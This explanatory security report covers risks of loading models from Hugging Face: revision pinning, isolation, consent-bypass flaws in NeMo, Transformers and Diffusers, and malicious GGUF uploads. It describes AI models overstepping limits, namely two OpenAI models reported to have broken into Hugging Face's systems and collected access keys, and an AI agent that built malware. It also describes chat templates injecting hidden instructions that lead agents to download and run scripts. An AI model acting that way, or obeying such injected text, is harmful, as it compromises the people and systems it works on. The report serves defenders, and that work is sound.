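The Hub keeps a history of each repository and gives every saved revision its own identifier. A user who requests a model only by name normally gets the newest revision, which may differ from the one a colleague tested last month. Hugging Face's download tools can also fetch a specific revision, so a team can inspect one, record its identifier and use that revision everywhere.

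This helps only if the first copy was safe, so users should also check which account uploaded the model. An attacker can give an altered copy almost the same name as the original. Some publishers also sign their changes with a cryptographic key, but Hugging Face points out that a signature proves where a file came from, not that it is safe.

Even a reputable source can be hacked. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its AI models had hacked into Hugging Face's data processing systems, DW reported. A team that keeps its own copy of a model it has checked is less exposed if someone later tampers with the publisher's repository.

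#### Scanning and reading the settings

Anyone who downloads a model from the Hub should check its scan results before loading it. A warning is a good reason to investigate before going further, although some warnings concern harmless code. A clean result is weaker evidence than a warning, particularly for a new upload. Guardian scans only public repositories on the Hub, so a company that receives a model by email or from a private repository needs its own scanner.

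Users of these three libraries can also check the settings themselves by searching the copy that the library will load for target entries. In an ordinary model, the targets name parts of the library, PyTorch or a related package. A target that names something unrelated to building a model is a strong warning sign. Normal-looking targets are weaker evidence that a model is safe, because an attacker can disguise the name.

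#### Loading a model in isolation

Isolation is the most valuable of the four precautions for a model from a stranger, because it limits the damage even from an undiscovered flaw. Both versions of Protect AI's alert page recommend it. The user loads the model in a container or virtual machine, which separates a program from the rest of the computer, and keeps passwords, access keys and private files out of it.

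A container that can read the user's whole home folder offers little protection, because many programs keep their access keys there. The Hub may require an access key to download a restricted model, so it is safer to download the files outside the container and then copy them in. Turning off the container's internet connection before loading the model makes it much harder for hostile code to send anything out.

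Isolation has limits, because attackers sometimes escape containers and the model still needs data to work on. If a hospital uses an isolated speech model to transcribe consultations, hostile code could read or alter the recordings. A test run without visible problems doesn't prove that the model is safe to move to an ordinary computer, since the code may do nothing noticeable until it finds a key to steal.

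## Other flaws that run code when a model is loaded

Looking beyond Hydra, Unit 42 ended its January 2026 report by saying that model formats may be secure on their own, but "there is a very large attack surface in the code that consumes them." Flaws that other researchers published in the following months mostly support this, although none of the published descriptions mentions Hydra.

### How many libraries could share the Hydra flaw

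Unit 42 supported its claim with its count of almost 50 libraries that used Hydra "in some manner".

That phrase covers many harmless uses. A library can use Hydra to assemble the settings for a training run without calling instantiate(), or call it only on settings that come with the library. A library has the flaw only if it passes instantiate() an unchecked target from a downloaded model.

The figure of 50 is therefore only a rough upper limit. Outsiders can't make it much more precise, because Unit 42 published neither the list nor the number of libraries it examined closely. A programmer can check one library by finding each call to instantiate() and tracing where its settings come from, but this would miss calls in users' own scripts, as with FlexTok.

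The count also leaves out libraries, including Hugging Face's Transformers, that let a downloaded setting determine in some other way which code runs.

### Ways around the consent switch

Some models need Python code that no library includes, so their repositories supply it. Hugging Face's libraries are supposed to run such code only if the user sets an option called `trust_remote_code` to True. The option is False by default, and many companies forbid their staff to change it. In 2026, researchers described ways to bypass this option in NeMo, Transformers and Diffusers.

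#### NeMo

NeMo can import language models from the Hub, and several of its importers had the option permanently set to True. Anyone who imported a model with one of these also ran whatever Python code came with it, without warning. Inga Cherny of the security company Cato Networks found the problem and describes it in *New Vulnerabilities in NVIDIA NeMo and Meta PyTorch Enable Full System Compromise* (2026).

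This mistake is simpler than the Hydra flaw, which came from overlooking what a function could do. NeMo's developers made a security decision on the user's behalf, perhaps for convenience, since some popular models don't load without running their own code.

Cherny reported the flaw on September 10, 2025, and the bug bounty program reproduced it within two days, but Nvidia did not accept it until February 5, 2026. Nvidia fixed it in version 2.6.1. The public description in OSV's *CVE-2025-33236* (2026) mentions only "malicious data" and code injection, not that NeMo had been overriding the consent option.

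#### Transformers

The Transformers flaw CVE-2026-4372 is the most similar to the Hydra flaws, because a line of text in config.json determined which code would run. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* explains how this happened.

Language models rely on a calculation called attention, which relates each part of a text to the others. In March 2025, Hugging Face began letting Transformers download fast versions of this calculation, called kernels, from the Hub as Python packages. If the attention setting contained the name of a Hub repository, Transformers downloaded the package and imported it, which ran its code.

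Transformers copied every entry in config.json into its own settings, including internal ones that its developers never meant a file to control. The developers had partly foreseen the danger, so the library discarded the public attention setting when reading a file and removed the internal version when saving one. But it kept the internal version when reading a file, and that version controlled the download. An attacker could therefore name their own package in config.json, and Transformers would download it without checking `trust_remote_code`.

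In January 2026, Unit 42 cited Hugging Face's core libraries as a safe way to rebuild a model from text, but the version of Transformers current at the time was unsafe in one case. The dangerous value was simple text, like a Hydra target, and the harm came from what the library did with it.

The attack also needed an optional package called kernels. Pluto Security counts about 232 million downloads of vulnerable Transformers versions while the flaw was open, but only about 1.7 million of kernels. It argues that this concentrated the risk instead of reducing it, because companies with powerful graphics processors are the most likely to install kernels. Those companies may well be the more valuable targets, but kernels had less than one percent as many downloads, so far fewer computers were exposed than the Transformers figure suggests.

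Hugging Face fixed the flaw in version 5.3.0 on March 4, 2026, ten days after Pluto Security first submitted its report. The fix adds a small block list of two internal settings that Transformers now ignores. It also requires consent for any kernel from outside Hugging Face's official collection. The consent requirement is the stronger change because it applies at the point where the code would run, no matter how the kernel's name reached that point.

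The release notes mentioned a security vulnerability briefly, in an item about kernels, and the CVE entry appeared 81 days after the fix. Nearly three months after the release, vulnerable versions still made up about 23 percent of weekly downloads.

OSV's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) lists every version before 5.3.0 as having the flaw, while Pluto Security lists only 4.56.0 to 5.2.x. The narrower range is more convincing because Pluto Security identifies the code change that introduced the flaw in August 2025. The OSV entry gives a severity score of 7.8, lower than the 9.6 Pluto Security proposed. Hugging Face classified the attack as local, requiring no account but some action by the user. FIRST's guide classifies a malicious file that somebody downloads and opens the same way.

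A second Transformers flaw affected LightGlue, a model that matches points between two images. A LightGlue model's settings can contain the settings of another model, which Transformers also loads. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026), the library took `trust_remote_code` for this inner model from the downloaded config.json. An attacker's file could therefore enable remote code even if the user had refused it. Hydra's maintainers keep allow lists out of configurations to prevent this. The entry, published on June 3, lists version 5.2.0 as affected and gives no fixed version.

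#### Diffusers

Diffusers is Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio. It checked for the user's consent to run custom code, but at a different step from the one that ran the code. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) explains that Diffusers first downloaded a model's settings and looked for signs of custom code. If it found any and the user had not agreed, it stopped. Otherwise it downloaded the rest of the repository, read the settings again from the disk, and loaded the code they specified. An attacker could bypass the consent check by making the second step load code that the first had missed.

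Zaban and Shani, of the security company Zafran, found two ways to do this. In CVE-2026-44827, the two steps used slightly different rules to recognize custom code, so a file with a particular name passed the check and ran. In CVE-2026-45804, the attacker changed the repository between the two downloads.

The second attack is hard to aim at one person, because the gap lasted only about 0.3 seconds in Zafran's tests. The attacker would need a popular repository, and could switch its files back and forth so that a few users happened to download at the wrong moment. Requesting a fixed revision should prevent this, because both downloads then come from the same saved copy.

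The GitHub user Vancir reported three more variants, which share the identifier CVE-2026-44513. In one, someone combined a model from one repository with code from another, and Diffusers checked only the model's repository. In the other two, someone loaded a model from their own disk, and Diffusers skipped the consent check because it was part of the download step. This is a problem for teams that keep local copies of models, which is otherwise good practice.

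Hugging Face fixed all five variants in Diffusers 0.38.0, which Zafran says it released on April 30, 2026. Diffusers now performs the check where it loads the code.

Zaban and Shani also found a related flaw in Transformers that affects users who have agreed to run a repository's code. In some cases the library reads the settings from one revision of the repository but fetches the code from a newer one. An attacker who controls the repository can therefore replace code that the user may have reviewed before agreeing to run it. Transformers prints a warning but still runs the new code. Hugging Face has acknowledged the flaw, but Zaban and Shani do not list a fixed version.

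### Code saved before the user agrees

CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026), a notice from a security coordination center at Carnegie Mellon University, describes a milder failure. A repository can supply its own code for generating text. Transformers versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 downloaded that code and saved it to disk before asking for the user's consent. They did not run it without permission, but the file stayed there even if the user refused.

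A stranger's file on the disk is not dangerous in itself, since downloading any model puts one there, but Transformers saves this one in a folder where it keeps code for later use. CERT/CC warns that the library might use the file during a later load that the user does trust. CERT/CC does not report that anyone has made this work, so the flaw looks considerably less serious than the ones that ran code immediately.

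CERT/CC notified Hugging Face on August 4, 2026. When it published the notice on September 1, it had received no statement and no patch was available. CERT/CC advises users to avoid using the feature with untrusted repositories and to inspect or clear the folder from time to time.

### NeMo's checkpoints

Nvidia also had to fix NeMo several times because it loaded saved data without sufficient checks. This flaw is listed in the catalogue as "deserialization of untrusted data", where deserialization means turning a stored file back into working objects. Loading pickle files is the best-known example.

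Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-33241* (2026) reproduces Nvidia's February entry for a flaw in versions before 2.6.1 that is triggered by loading a malicious file. A flaw in checkpoint loading followed in March and affected versions before 2.6.2, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24157* (2026). The third entry, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24228* (2026), is dated June 16 and covers versions before 2.7.3.

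Nvidia's descriptions are each a sentence or two long and don't name the file format. Pickle seems the most likely format, because NeMo's checkpoints can contain it. If so, NeMo must have loaded some checkpoints without PyTorch's restricted loader, or with an allow list that was too broad.

All three have a severity score of 7.8. Nvidia again recorded that exploiting the March flaw requires no user action. But the Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA NeMo Framework Deserialization of Untrusted Data Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) states that the target must open a malicious file or visit a malicious page. It probably describes the same flaw, since it links to the same Nvidia bulletin as MITRE's *CVE-2026-24157*.

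Users who upgraded to NeMo 2.3.2 because of Unit 42's report were therefore protected from the Hydra attack but not from these other flaws. Only versions 2.7.3 and later include all the fixes.

| Flaw | What went wrong | Fixed version |
|---|---|---|
| **NeMo, CVE-2025-33236** | NeMo consented to remote code for the user | 2.6.1 |
| **Transformers, CVE-2026-4372** | A setting chose code to download and run | 5.3.0 |
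| **Transformers, CVE-2026-5241** | Downloaded settings overrode the user's refusal | None listed |
| **Diffusers, CVE-2026-44827, 45804 and 44513** | The consent check and the loading step could see different code | 0.38.0 |
| **Transformers, CVE-2026-80047** | Code reached the disk before consent, but did not run | None on September 1, 2026 |
| **NeMo, CVE-2025-33241** | NeMo trusted saved data | 2.6.1 |
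| **NeMo, CVE-2026-24157** | NeMo trusted saved data | 2.6.2 |
| **NeMo, CVE-2026-24228** | NeMo trusted saved data | 2.7.3 |

### Meta's refusal of a PyTorch report

Hugging Face and Nvidia accepted that their libraries were at fault in most of these cases. Meta rejected a report about PyTorch, and the disagreement is about how much a loading function should protect its users.

The report concerned PyTorch's weights-only loader, which limits the functions that a pickle file can call. Cherny found that the loader did not check the stated size of an array of weights against the amount of data in the file. If a file listed a large array but contained only a tiny one, PyTorch would reserve a small piece of memory but let the program read and write far past the end of it. Programmers call this a buffer overflow, and attackers have long used such errors to take control of programs.

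Cherny reported this on December 23, 2025, and Meta closed the report as out of scope on January 29, 2026. Cherny's is the only detailed public account, and it doesn't include Meta's reasons.

There is a reasonable defence of Meta. The weights-only option restricts which functions a file may call, and Cherny's file does not get around that restriction. Cherny also calls the result remote code execution but describes only the overflow, without showing how an attacker could use it to run code of their choice. That step can be difficult on modern systems. Treating every crash from a malformed file as a vulnerability would also leave the developers of a large numerical library little time for other work.

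Most users, however, take the weights-only option to mean that a stranger's file is safe to open. According to Pluto Security, a CVE entry from April 2025 had already described a way for a crafted file to run code in PyTorch despite this option, and NVD scored it 9.8. It makes little difference to the victim whether the code arrives through a forbidden function or through corrupted memory.

Cherny has the better case, though the overflow may be less serious than the write-up suggests. The argument for blaming the libraries that called Hydra was that their developers, unlike Hydra's, knew where the settings came from. With PyTorch the position is reversed, because the loader has access to both the claimed size and the real data, while the program that calls it normally has access to neither until loading has finished. Comparing the claimed and real sizes would also reject very few legitimate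 models, unlike an allow list.

### Malicious models found in 2026

Attackers published harmful models on the Hub in 2026, but the documented cases do not involve the Hydra flaws. The most thoroughly described case is in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026). On November 26, Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the Hub and found five malicious models from two accounts. The models had been downloaded 2,428 times by the next day.

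All five were in GGUF, a format that people often use to run language models on their own computers. A GGUF file includes a chat template, a small program that arranges a conversation into the text the model reads. The usual GGUF software runs templates in a restricted environment, where they can't reach the rest of the computer. The attackers used the template to add instructions that the user never saw, without trying to break out of that environment.

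Two of the models contained a Windows program that gives an attacker remote control of the computer. It was hidden after the weights, where loading software doesn't read. The template instructed the model to begin every answer with a command, and a user who copied and ran that command would extract and start the program. The other three models targeted AI agents with permission to run commands. Their template inserted a false instruction to download and run a script.

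ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) states, "Nothing happens just from loading these files." A person or an agent had to run a command afterwards, whereas loading was enough with the Hydra flaws. The five models are therefore no evidence that anyone exploited those flaws. The scan doesn't rule out exploitation either, because it looked for harmful templates and hidden data, not altered Hydra targets.

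The title's "2400+ victims" is too strong. Düzgün notes that the Hub counts downloads, not people, and some of those downloads were probably harmless. The two models with the hidden program account for 1,946 of the total, and the attacker didn't add the instruction that activates it until November 26. Anyone who downloaded them earlier has the program on disk but not the template that would lead them to start it.

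Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* that Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by November 29. An identical copy of one file, which had been downloaded 173 times, was still available from Ollama, another service for downloading models.

Safetensors would have stopped the half of this method that appends a program to the model file, because its loader rejects a file that contains anything beyond the declared weights. But safetensors models also have chat templates, usually in a separate text file, and those can carry the same hidden instructions.

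Two other attacks also required the user to do something. Pluto Security reports that in spring 2026 the security company HiddenLayer disclosed a repository that reached about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. It contained a program that stole passwords, but the victim had to start a script by hand. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a fake Llama model that JFrog found in November. The model's config.json pointed to the attacker's Python files, which ran if the user had set `trust_remote_code` to True. An AI agent had built the model, and the first known victim was the computer the agent was working on. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the attacker's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of other victims.

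The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's models was closer to what Unit 42 had warned about, though it used a dataset instead of a model file. Zaban and Shani write that the dataset exploited two weaknesses in Hugging Face's data-processing software to run code on one of its machines. The intruders then collected access keys and reached several internal systems. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had altered any public models.
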